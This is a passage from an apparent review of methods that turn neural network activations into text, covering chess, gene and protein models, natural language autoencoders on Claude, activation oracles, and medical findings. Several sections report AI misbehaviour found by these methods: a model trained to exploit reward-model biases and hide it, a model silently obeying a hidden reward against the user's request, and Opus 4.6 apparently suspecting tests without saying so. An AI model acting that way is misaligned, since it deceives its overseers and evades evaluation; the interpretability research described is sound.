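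QUEEN's prose is weaker still. GPT-5.6 Sol marked explanations from 1 to 5 for how correctly they used chess concepts such as forks and outposts, where 3 meant generally correct but with serious errors in using those concepts. QUEEN averaged 2.76, compared with 3.30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.61 for Sol itself. Sol also marked its own explanations, so the exact difference may not be reliable, but QUEEN's errors are easy to find. A sample explanation in the paper describes a black knight on f8 as "still on its starting square", although knights start on b8 and g8.

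These errors probably persist because the loop uses Stockfish to check the moves but has no check on the explanations. If the explanation of a later position describes a fork that isn't there, the false claim can pass into the merged explanation and then into the next round of training. The paper gives a similar reason and adds that the loop can't teach QUEEN to describe ideas it has never seen put into words.

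It is also unclear whose knowledge the words express. QUEEN's developers worried that the model might copy Leela's move and attach a justification. To check, they collected 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value. QUEEN chose a different move from Leela in 53.8% of them, and in 14.7% its move wasn't among Leela's top five. The developers take this as a sign that QUEEN doesn't simply reproduce Leela's choices.

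The result may equally mean that QUEEN's text doesn't report Leela's reasons. An explanation of why QUEEN's move is best can't be Leela's reason for choosing a different move, and even when the two agree, their reasons could differ. The test also isn't strong evidence against copying, because when five moves are almost equally good, even a slightly inaccurate copy would often choose a different one.

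The vocabulary came from Sol's explanations and SmolLM3's original training, not from Leela. In another version, the researchers replaced Sol's explanations with templates based on the terms of Stockfish's old handwritten formula. After three rounds, that version was stronger than QUEEN at the same stage (2497 against 2346), so the same activations can support good play alongside explanations from different sources. QUEEN's explanations might still be its own reasons, since it writes them before it names the move, but the paper doesn't test this.

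Researchers could test more directly whether the text describes what is in Leela by changing Leela's activations and seeing whether the text changes to match. Jenner and colleagues showed that overwriting Leela's activations for one square can make it miss a combination. QUEEN reads each square separately, so researchers could overwrite one square's activations and check whether QUEEN's explanation stops mentioning the combination. Researchers have already run tests of this kind in biology.

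### A gene's name is enough

Fatehi (2026), in *Inter-Model Semantic Hub*, joined the DNA network Evo 2 to four language models without training either side. For each of 8,319 human genes, Fatehi computed x, Evo 2's average activation over the gene's DNA, and t, the language model's own average activation when it reads the gene's symbol, protein name and description. A standard statistical fit then gave the matrix W that best predicts one from the other:

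t ≈ t̄ + (x − x̄)W

Here t̄ and x̄ are averages over all the genes. To ask about a new gene, Fatehi applied this formula to its DNA and inserted the result at an early layer of the language model, in place of a few blank tokens. The questions had five options and covered topics such as the gene's biological pathway. Fatehi fixed the analysis plan in advance and ran the main test once, on 7,208 questions about genes not used in the fit.

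| What the language model received about the gene | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| Converted activation | 37–46% |
| Converted activation for a shuffled copy of the DNA | 20% |
| Converted activation for a different gene | 20% |
| Text-based activation of the most similar known gene | 34–42% |
| The DNA as letters | 20% |
| The gene's symbol, in text | 41–59% |

The ranges cover the four language models, and the last two rows come from a separate set of questions. The DNA matters, since shuffling it or substituting another gene's DNA removes the whole gain. But finding the most similar known gene achieves most of the gain, and writing the gene's symbol does at least as well. Fatehi concludes that the language model gets the gene's identity from the expert's internal state, then answers using information it already had.

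The comparison between activations and text therefore gives the opposite result from LLAMIA's. For these questions, a gene's symbol, a single word, conveys at least as much as the converted activation. Text loses little when the useful content is an existing name and the reader knows the facts that go with it, but a chess position usually has no such name.

Fatehi also damaged the genes to see whether the answers would change. Deleting one letter near the start of a gene makes nearly the whole protein nonsense, yet in exploratory tests on two larger language models, accuracy changed by at most 0.3 percentage points. The answers still described the normal gene. As with QUEEN, answers can be true of the domain without describing the particular input.

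In some cases, the converted activation carries more information than a lookup would provide. For genes from yeast, a plant and microbes that had no detectable human relative, copying from the most similar human gene did no better than chance, but answers based on the converted activation were still correct 36% to 40% of the time. The activation conveyed a rough idea of what the gene does, but the experiments don't show that the language model learned any biological fact it didn't already know.

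### Testing the answer by mutating the protein

It is also unclear whether systems that describe proteins in free text do more than recall a similar example. Prot2Text-V2 joins a protein network to a language model. Lu and colleagues scored its descriptions at 39.0 out of 100 for overlap in wording with the reference texts. Copying the description of the most similar training protein, as measured in the activations that Prot2Text-V2 reads, scored 42.9. Prot2Text-V2 scored only 15.9 on proteins whose descriptions did not appear in the training data.

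RumiFold, Lu and colleagues' own system, scored 41.0 overall and 19.3 on those new proteins. It starts from a protein network's activations and answers questions using the activations it computes itself while predicting the protein's shape. The same language model did worse when it read the activations of ESMFold2, a dedicated shape predictor, scoring 0.638 for listing functions compared with RumiFold's 0.683. A version that read only the original protein network's activations and never learned about shapes also scored 0.638.

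Lu and colleagues then tested whether RumiFold's answers depend on the parts of a protein that do the chemistry. They took 1,448 enzymes that RumiFold had correctly called catalytic, meaning able to speed up a reaction. In each one, they replaced the residues that carry out the reaction, and their close neighbours, with a simple amino acid. RumiFold stopped calling 32% of these proteins catalytic, compared with 3% when the researchers replaced the same number of other residues. They then kept the mutations but restored RumiFold's original activations at the mutated sites, which recovered 90% of the lost answers. Restoring activations elsewhere recovered only 3%.

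This is good evidence that some of the answers depend on what RumiFold computed about those particular residues. It goes further than the chess studies, which showed that activations improve performance but didn't trace a statement to the activations that produced it. However, the answers were only yes or no, and RumiFold still classified 68% of the damaged enzymes as catalytic. Lu and colleagues point out that a mutant keeps the enzyme's overall shape and family, so RumiFold may be recognising the family.

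In one case, RumiFold relied on the same site that biochemists had found. Experiments in 2023 showed that the human protein TMEM68 stops working when a particular histidine is mutated. Lu and colleagues had excluded the protein and its close relatives from the training on functions and sites, though a bovine version with only general labels remained in a later stage. When RumiFold named the protein's function, it gave that histidine more attention than any other residue. Erasing the histidine from its activations lowered the probability of the answer "catalytic" from 0.85 to 0.65. But across 369 other enzymes, erasing the known active site usually changed the answer much less than erasing the residues with the most attention. RumiFold therefore often seems to rely on parts of the protein that a biochemist wouldn't cite to explain its function.

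## Language models asked to report what they have learned

LLAMIA and QUEEN need a language model because Leela can't write. If the expert is itself a language model, researchers can ask it what it has learned. To check the answer, they choose a pattern, hide it in the training data without any description of it, and ask the model to describe it after training.

### Naming a hidden pattern

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, ran five experiments of this kind on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long out of date. In one, they trained GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 distances between known cities and a place they called "City 50337". The place was Paris, but no single distance reveals this. After training, with none of the distances in the prompt, the model named the hidden city correctly 56% of the time, averaged over five cities.

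In another experiment, the training data gave inputs and outputs for 19 simple arithmetic functions, such as adding 14 or dividing by three and rounding down. Each function had a random six-letter name. The researchers never trained the model on definitions, but it could write correct ones in Python for most of the simple functions. It had more trouble with functions that both multiply and add.

A model can also learn a pattern that it can't describe. When the training data came from an unnamed mixture of two functions, GPT-3.5 learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly, but it did poorly, though better than chance, at picking the two functions from a list of five. In another test, models had to learn from individual flips whether a biased coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models often chose the wrong answer,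 even though they had learned something about the coin's bias. Those trained on the 80% coin consistently gave the answer "0.8" a higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin did, and this difference alone was enough to classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models correctly.

The model had learned the short expressions "Paris" and "x + 14" before the experiment, so training only had to connect a new label to one of them. Fatehi's language models had a similar advantage, because a gene's symbol was enough for them to recall what they had learned about it. A chess concept with no name would be a harder test.

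Betley and colleagues (2025) applied the method to behaviour. They trained models on examples of risk-seeking or risk-averse behaviour, and the models could then describe their own attitude to risk with significant accuracy, according to *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025). No example in the training data stated the attitude, and the prompt gave no clue to it. However, training a model to take risks may also make it more likely to call itself a risk-taker without examining anything inside itself.

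### Reporting numerical weights

An attitude to risk takes one word to report. Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models could report numbers. They invented the tastes of 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, was buying a flat. The two options always differed in the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the character preferred the option with the higher value of

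w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

where each x is an attribute and each w is a weight drawn at random between −100 and 100. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, so common sense was no guide.

The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them any weights. The models then made new choices, and the researchers estimated the models' weights from these choices. In separate conversations, so that they couldn't look back at their choices, the models reported how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The table gives the correlation between the reported and estimated weights.

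| Weights and training | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, reports from the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Random weights, after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Before GPT-4o was trained to report its weights, its reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in them. After training on 50 examples of correct reports about other characters, that figure rose to about 55%. People asked to report their own weights have done about as well, with their reports accounting for about 64% of the variation in the best case.

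The last two rows cover characters for whom the researchers had instilled no preferences. The improvement there is encouraging but harder to interpret, because the model was guessing what someone like Jean Valjean would want in a breakfast cereal, and general knowledge about people could produce both the choices and the reports. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the models introspect at all, since training on choices may have taught them to give matching reports as a side effect.

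These reports cover five weights at a time. The Go evaluation that interstice imagined had 20,000, and the experiment does not show how accuracy would change with so many.

### Whether a model is its own best explainer

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained a copy of a model to answer questions about events inside the model's network. They took the correct answers from existing methods and compared the copy with other models that had the same training.

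One task was to predict what a model would output if researchers overwrote one of its activations, much as Jenner and colleagues did with Leela. Another was to predict whether the model would change its answer to a multiple-choice question if they removed a hint such as "Hint: B". A trained copy of Qwen3-8B predicted the original Qwen3-8B's behavior exactly right in 64.0% of the overwriting cases and 83.4% of the hint cases. A trained copy of Llama-3.1-8B, which comes from another company, predicted Qwen3-8B's behavior exactly right in 54.1% and 58.1%. Without the training, Qwen3-8B was right about itself in 5.0% and 8.9%. It predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in 8.6% of cases, but the answer changed in about half.

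In the remaining task, the explainer received a direction from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and had to describe the text that activates it. The first column of scores measures agreement with existing labels for sparse autoencoder features, from 0 to 100. The second column covers whole activations, which the explainers had not seen in training. For these, another model used each description to predict where the direction would be active, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

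| Explainer | Features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target itself | 76.2 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3-8B, a close relative | 77.0 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, after aligning its activations with the target's | 74.1 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, without alignment | 63.9 | 0.13 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 0.43 |

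Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own workings. For this task, similarity to the target seems a better explanation, because the close relative did as well as the target. The much larger Llama model did worse, but improved greatly once the researchers aligned its activations with the target's. On whole activations, every trained explainer from outside the target's immediate family did worse than the target did without any training.

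### From activation to text and back

Li and colleagues could train only on questions that some other method had already answered. A natural language autoencoder needs no correct answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and apply it to Anthropic's Claude models. It works like this:

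1. The target model reads some text, and the researchers record its activation h at one layer and one token.
2. A copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt with h in place of one of the tokens. It writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
3. A second copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that produced h. It reads the description, but not the original text, and outputs an estimate ĥ.
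4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared distance between h and ĥ.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement: it writes descriptions, and training favours the ones from which the reconstructor gets closest to h. The researchers measure success as

variance recovered = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

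This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even in English. In some early runs, the text became gibberish while the variance recovered kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent this in two ways. Before the main training, they give both copies a warm start on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 writes from the original text, as guesses at what a language model would be thinking at that point. The warm start alone recovers 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. During the main training, they penalize the verbalizer for drifting too far from the way it wrote after the warm start.

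The two copies could still develop a private code, like the synonyms that worked on language models but made no sense to people. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. It recovered only slightly less variance, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

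### How much of the text is true

The descriptions contain many false statements. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about the general theme of the original text were correct, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details. In one example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the description of a text about Korean historical records named a specific source that the text never mentioned. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

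These figures cover only claims that someone can check against the original text. Claims about what the model is doing with the text are harder to check and may not be as reliable.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise readers to look for themes, to give more weight to a claim that recurs at several nearby tokens, and to confirm it by another method. They did this when an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, and before any obvious cue in the prompt. This led the researchers to suspect a fault in the training data, and they found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the replies.

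### Editing the description

Researchers can also test a description by editing it and seeing whether the model's behaviour follows. Opus 4.6 tends to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written the second line, the verbalizer's text already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrots" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house", and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference to the model's activation:

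h → h + α‖h‖ · (ĥ_edited − ĥ_original) / ‖ĥ_edited − ĥ_original‖

where α sets the strength of the change. The edit worked about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" as the most common new endings. Some of the other results were odd, such as "a mouse in a house of a cat".

This might only show that adding a direction for "mouse" makes the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference, odd answers became much more common, even though the edit didn't mention any number. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's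 public service.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". In October 2026 the philosophers Šekrst and Geld argued in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the method doesn't establish that it turns thoughts into text. They point out that the reconstructor only needs enough information to identify which activation to produce, not information about what the activation does.

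They imagine a two-part description of a state: that it is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough to locate the activation, the reconstruction might be just as good without the second, or with a false claim in its place, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class. When a false claim does change the reconstruction, the score depends on how far it moves the result from h, not on whether the claim is true.

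*How robust are natural language autoencoders* offers some evidence for this. It describes two autoencoders trained on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, one with the usual warm start. For the other, the researchers told Claude to make every statement in its summaries false.

| Warm start | Variance recovered | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
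| False statements | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

An autoencoder can reconstruct almost as well when nearly everything it writes is false. This may be partly because Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when it invented the rest. An autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of each summary, which deals with that last word, still recovered 67% of the variance. Training did remove useless content. When every summary in the warm start ended with a call to destroy Carthage, that sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 steps.

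These autoencoders were much less accurate than Anthropic's. But Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 recovered less variance, 0.61, and produced far more plausible claims, which is another sign that the variance score doesn't measure whether the claims are true.

Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat reconstruction as proof, and that editing a description does test whether a state affects behaviour. They accept that the "reward" edit shows a causal connection, but they don't think it shows that the state is a belief. The state could instead represent the instructions or be a tendency towards certain outputs. That seems right, though for many purposes it would be enough to know that changing the description changes the behaviour in the way its words suggest.

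Their concern is more serious where nobody can observe the truth. The descriptions suggest that Opus 4.6 sometimes suspects it is being tested without saying so. This suspicion appeared in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced it. When researchers made the prompts more realistic, the suspicion became less common or stayed as common as before. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that tracked only the artificial style of test questions would change the same way.

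They propose printing the part of a description that identifies a state separately from the part that explains it, and treating the explanation as a hypothesis until an intervention has tested it. They would also publish the error rate for claims that people can check, as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims that people can't check.

### Asking an activation a question

An activation oracle answers a specific question about an activation instead of describing it freely. Like the verbalizer, it is a fine-tuned copy of the target model that receives activations in place of some of its tokens. Karvonen and colleagues, who introduced the name, trained it on questions with known answers, such as questions about instructions the target had received but the oracle couldn't see. The oracle is supposed to generalise to questions whose answers nobody knows. In *When Activation Oracles Learn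 Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) tested oracles on models they had trained to keep a word secret, such as "leaf" or "moon". When a model hinted at its word without using it, the oracle named the exact word in 93% of cases.

Further training on the model under study made the oracle worse. For one group of models with a secret word, an oracle trained on the original model named the word in 94% of cases. The rate was 71% for an oracle trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for one trained on a model with the same secret, although a probe could still find the word in that last oracle's activations. An oracle's failure to mention something is therefore weak evidence that it isn't there.

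Questions also encourage models to guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could raise or lower an oracle's score by ten percentage points. They also found that an oracle's made-up answers were harder to spot than a verbalizer's, because the question suggests what a plausible answer would look like.

### Whether the text adds anything to the input

A description could be accurate and still contain nothing that a reader couldn't get from the original text. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, starts from a simple limit. The target model computes the activation from the conversation, and the verbalizer sees only the activation. For any fact that the conversation settles,

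information in description ≤ information in activation ≤ information in conversation

so someone who can read the conversation has no need of the description for such facts. They are still a useful test, because the right answer is known.

Denamganaï gave language models a description of a conversation and asked them to pick its true summary from a set of candidates. On the scale used here, guessing scores 0% and a perfect result scores 100%. When the false candidates described other conversations, readers given descriptions from Qwen2.5-7B scored 58% to 74%. When the false candidates changed only one or two claims, a reader scored 12% with Qwen's descriptions and about 25% with those from Google's Gemma-3-12B. The same reader scored 92% to 100% when given the conversation itself. The descriptions were good enough to tell conversations apart but lost most of the details.

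The more important test concerned whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which the conversation doesn't settle. Denamganaï determined this by running the model again without the hint. A probe could detect from the activation whether the hint had caused the answer, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and readers could infer little from them about its effect. An activation oracle, given only a general request, did little better.

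Li and colleagues' trained copy of Qwen3-8B usually predicted the effect of a hint correctly, though it had the advantages of seeing the whole question and being trained on exactly this task. Still, the contrast suggests that a model can state this kind of fact when someone knows to ask about it and has training examples, but tends to leave it out of an open-ended description. To give a full written account, a model would have to include the fact without being asked about it.

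Denamganaï also proved that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will understand the description. Suppose a chess verbalizer always swapped the words "White" and "Black". If the reconstructor swapped them back, the score would be unchanged, but the description would mislead every reader.

Models that hide a word provide better evidence of information beyond the input. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave the same prompt to a secretive model and to the original it came from, and subtracted one activation from the other. The verbalizer used this difference to name the secret word for most of the models they tested. The most informative tokens came before the user's prompt, so the word was neither in the input nor in anything the model had written. However, the secret was a single common word,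 which is about the easiest thing to put into a description.

It can also be unclear whether the information in a description comes from the activation or from the verbalizer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned from invented documents about the biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The model then learned to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. AI agents with access to the autoencoder's descriptions identified the cause of this behavior without seeing the training data, and some descriptions named the invented study. But the verbalizer was a copy of the same model, so it had learned from the documents too. The source of the information may not matter to an auditor, but it matters when a description is meant to show what one activation contains.

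### What a silent expert lacks

These methods start from a copy of the network being studied, which wouldn't work for a chess or protein network. A language model's later layers already turn its activations into words, whereas Leela's turn them into moves. Researchers would have to use an unrelated language model as the verbalizer, as LLAMIA and QUEEN do in different ways. Li and colleagues' results suggest that using a different network as the verbalizer reduces accuracy considerably even when both networks are language models, although aligning them first recovered part of the loss.

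The warm start would also be harder to arrange. Claude can guess what matters to a language model in a passage because both learned to predict text. But if given a chess position, Claude would write the kind of commentary that Hebbar and colleagues found full of errors, and the penalty would then keep the verbalizer close to that style. The verbalizer could end up resembling ARC's human simulator, describing what a commentator would see in the position and adding whatever detail helped the reconstructor.

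Reconstruction would also be a weaker test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their verbalizer can't copy out its input, which is longer than the 500 tokens it may write. But a chess position fits into fewer than 100 characters. A verbalizer could list the pieces, and a reconstructor containing a copy of Leela could run the network and recover the activation almost perfectly. The text wouldn't have to explain why any move is good. To get anything more informative, researchers would have to use a reconstructor that can't do Leela's calculations. The score would then depend on how much the reader can compute, as information does in Finzi and colleagues' definition.

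Another option is to train the language model itself on a game until it plays better than people. The same network would then have both the skill and the vocabulary to describe it, and researchers could question it as Treutlein's and Plunkett's teams did. They would have to expect gaps in its answers, like those in GPT-3.5's answers about the mixture of two functions.

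## Case reports: single findings from medicine and science put into words

Doctors who use a model to predict cancer may need to know only the one or two factors that drive its predictions. Several teams, in medicine and elsewhere, have looked for a single such factor and named it. People can then measure the factor themselves and see how well it predicts without the model.

Most of these studies measure accuracy by the AUC. This is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1, so the share of a model's accuracy that a named factor recovers is

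share = (AUC of the factor − 0.5) / (AUC of the model − 0.5)

A factor could recover all of a model's accuracy and still rank patients in a different order from the model, so it also matters how much of the variation in the model's scores the factor explains.

### Tumour cells next to fat

In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) developed a network that predicts from microscope slides how likely a patient is to die of colorectal cancer. They used slides from 3,652 patients and told the network how long each patient had survived, but not which parts of the tumour mattered. What pathologists already record, such as the tumour's stage and grade, explained only 18% of the variation in the network's scores.

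To find out what else the network had learned, the researchers sorted small patches of the slides into 200 groups, using a second network that measures how similar two images look. They measured how much of each patient's tumour fell into each group and used these amounts to predict the first network's scores. The 200 groups explained 73% of the variation in those scores in one set of test patients and 80% in another, while ten of the groups explained 57% and 61%.

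Three pathologists then described the ten groups in words. The network gave the patches in one group an average risk score of 2.76, while no other group averaged more than 0.97. Those patches showed small clusters of abnormal tumour cells beside fat, which the researchers called the tumour-adipose feature. The pathologists' description of another group, which the network rated as low risk, begins with "out of focus regions". The blur may not have affected the score, since those patches also contained less aggressive tumour, but a search like this can find faults in the slides as well as biological features.

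The amount of the tumour-adipose feature predicted survival nearly as well as the whole network, recovering 81% of the network's accuracy in the first set of patients and 98% in the second. However, a computer measured the feature by counting patches, so these figures apply to the group of images and not yet to the name given to it. To see whether people could recognise the feature, Wulczyn and colleagues asked five people to pick it out in 200 patches. The two pathologists were right 87% and 90.5% of the time, and the three non-pathologists 90% to 95.5%. Five people are too few to compare the two groups, but the result suggests that people can learn the feature from its general appearance, without expert knowledge of what the words mean.

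L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues set a harder test in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (2023). Two pathologists studied example images, then looked for the feature in slides from 258 patients at an Italian hospital, using ordinary microscopes and no network. They graded it as absent, present in one place, present in several places, or widespread. They gave the same grade in 72% of cases and agreed in 90% of cases on whether the feature was widespread.

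With cancer stage taken into account, patients with the feature in several places or more died at 1.55 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 2.25). For deaths from the cancer, which the network had learned to predict, the ratio was 1.86, but the interval of 0.95 to 3.62 was consistent with no effect. Only 36 patients had died of the cancer. The result was clearer for patients in whom the feature was widespread, who died of the cancer at 2.29 times the rate of patients without it. These ratios can't be converted into a share of the network's accuracy, so the study doesn't show how much accuracy is lost when people do the scoring.

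The name "tumour-adipose feature" may also need correcting. Pathologists in Germany had independently described a similar feature, SARIFA, in which tumour cells touch fat cells directly. Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, checked 175 published examples of the tumour-adipose feature and found direct contact in 66.9%. The 25 most typical examples all had it, and none of 125 patches without the tumour-adipose feature did. In some of the examples without direct contact, the supposed tumour cells were really inflamed tissue or clusters of nerve cells.

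Among 138 patients whose tumours had no direct contact with fat, about a third still had the tumour-adipose feature, and their outcomes were not significantly worse. That is only about 45 patients, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that "touching fat" may be a better description than "near fat". People and a network found almost the same feature separately, which is reassuring but also means that finding it didn't require a network.

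Contact with fat also seems to be related to other networks' output, but it explains less of it. In *Deep learning-based H&E-derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, Reitsam, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined a different network that predicts survival. In 349 patients, the tumour's direct contact with fat, its depth and its spread to lymph nodes together explained 29.6% of the variation in that network's scores. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* found a related group of patches, with fat and inflamed tissue but fewer tumour cells. It warns that such groups may be too mixed for a precise definition to fit every patch.

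### Left-right differences in mammograms

Mirai is a network that estimates from a mammogram how likely a woman is to develop breast cancer over the next five years. Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), in *AsymMirai*, found a clue to how it works when they ran it on images of only one breast. Mirai needs images of both, so they used a mirror image for the missing breast, and Mirai rated every case as low risk. They then took complete examinations and replaced the images of one breast with mirror images of the other. Mirai still predicted low risk, even when the images showed lesions that needed attention.

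This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers removed the difference between the breasts and the predicted risk went down. To see how far the difference alone could go, they built a simpler model called AsymMirai. It keeps the layers of Mirai that process each image, but replaces the later ones with a comparison of the left and right breasts. A mammogram normally includes two views of each breast. In each view, AsymMirai finds the place where the two breasts differ most, and then averages the two differences:

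risk score = (largest difference in view 1 + largest difference in view 2) / 2

The table compares the accuracy of AsymMirai with the colorectal result.

| What the model predicts | AUC of the full model | AUC of the named factor | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year survival in colorectal cancer, first test set | 0.698 | 0.661 | 81% |
| Five-year survival in colorectal cancer, second test set | 0.686 | 0.682 | 98% |
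| Breast cancer within one year | 0.84 | 0.79 | 85% |
| Breast cancer within three years | 0.72 | 0.68 | 82% |
| Breast cancer within five years | 0.71 | 0.66 | 76% |

AsymMirai matches Mirai's accuracy more closely than it matches Mirai's scores. The two models' scores have a correlation of about 0.7, so asymmetry accounts for only about half of the variation in Mirai's (0.7² = 0.49). Donnelly and colleagues acknowledge that Mirai doesn't rely on asymmetry alone, and that they can't explain its decisions when the two models disagree. In one such case, a woman's breast implant was missing from one of her images, and the resulting asymmetry led AsymMirai to predict a moderate risk, while Mirai correctly predicted a low one.

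The word "asymmetry" also makes the calculation sound simpler than it is. AsymMirai compares lists of numbers that Mirai's trained layers compute from the images, not the images themselves, and the result isn't equivalent to what radiologists call asymmetry in their reports. A radiologist told only to look for differences between the breasts would probably recover much less than 76% of Mirai's accuracy.

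The finding has still been useful to other researchers. AsymMirai was especially accurate for women in whom it highlighted the same tissue at successive examinations, with a three-year AUC of 0.92 in a group of 183. *VMRA-MaR* (2025) builds this into a new risk model that gives more weight to a difference that stays in the same place over time. AsymMirai learned only from which women developed cancer, whereas *Mammo-FM* (2025) trains a similar comparison partly to imitate Mirai's scores. Doing the same with Mirai's own layers would better test how much of Mirai's output can be reproduced from asymmetry.

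### Chemical structures behind antibiotic predictions

Chemists can name what a model has found by drawing part of a molecule. Felix Wong and colleagues published an example in *Nature* in 2024. According to *Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research*, they measured how well 39,312 compounds killed bacteria and how toxic they were to human cells. They trained networks on the results, then used the networks to make predictions for more than 12 million other compounds.

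For promising compounds, they searched for the part of the molecule responsible for the prediction. They removed atoms and bonds step by step to find a smaller piece that the network still rated as active, so the explanation depends on the network's own scores. Such a piece is similar to the sufficient reasons that Barceló and colleagues studied, but weaker, because a larger molecule that contains it could still get a low score.

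Wong's team then tested 283 compounds in the laboratory. Those with the structures the search had found were more often active. One group of compounds worked against two kinds of drug-resistant bacteria and reduced infections in mice. *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* contrasts this work with the discovery of halicin, an antibiotic that an earlier network had identified without explanation.

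The laboratory tests show that the structures were good guides to new antibiotics, but they don't measure how much of the networks' accuracy the structures account for. A chemist can use a structure to choose which compounds to make next, but has to run further experiments to find out how they kill bacteria.

### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

In January 2026 Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, described one of the best-documented recent cases in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*. Researchers looked inside a network to name what it had learned. The network, Pleiades, is a seven-billion-parameter model from the company Prima Mente. It reads fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood, along with the chemical marks on them. A classifier built on Pleiades predicts whether the person has Alzheimer's disease.

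Goodfire first used probes and found that the classifier's activations contained information about both the length of each fragment and its methylation (chemical marks). To find out which of these the classifier used, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder and estimated how much each feature affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. This surprised the researchers because earlier work had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, not fragment length.

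They then built a simple model without Pleiades, from measurements of fragment length. They considered seven measurements in each of 354 regions of the genome, or 2,478 in total, and kept 11. They trained the model on 81 people and tested it on 25 from another study.

| Information in the simple model | AUC on 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
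| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Type of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The intervals overlap too much for the test to establish that fragment length is a better guide than methylation. The report's text gives no AUC for the full classifier, so readers can't calculate how much of its performance fragment length recovers. The combined model did no better than chance on people with Parkinson's disease (0.51), which is some evidence that it hadn't just learned to detect any brain disease.

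Goodfire points out that fragment length could reflect the disease or how the data were collected. The nine features could also track something else that varies with length, an uncertainty that also applies to feature labels in protein and cell models. A biologist would need new blood samples and laboratory experiments to settle this.

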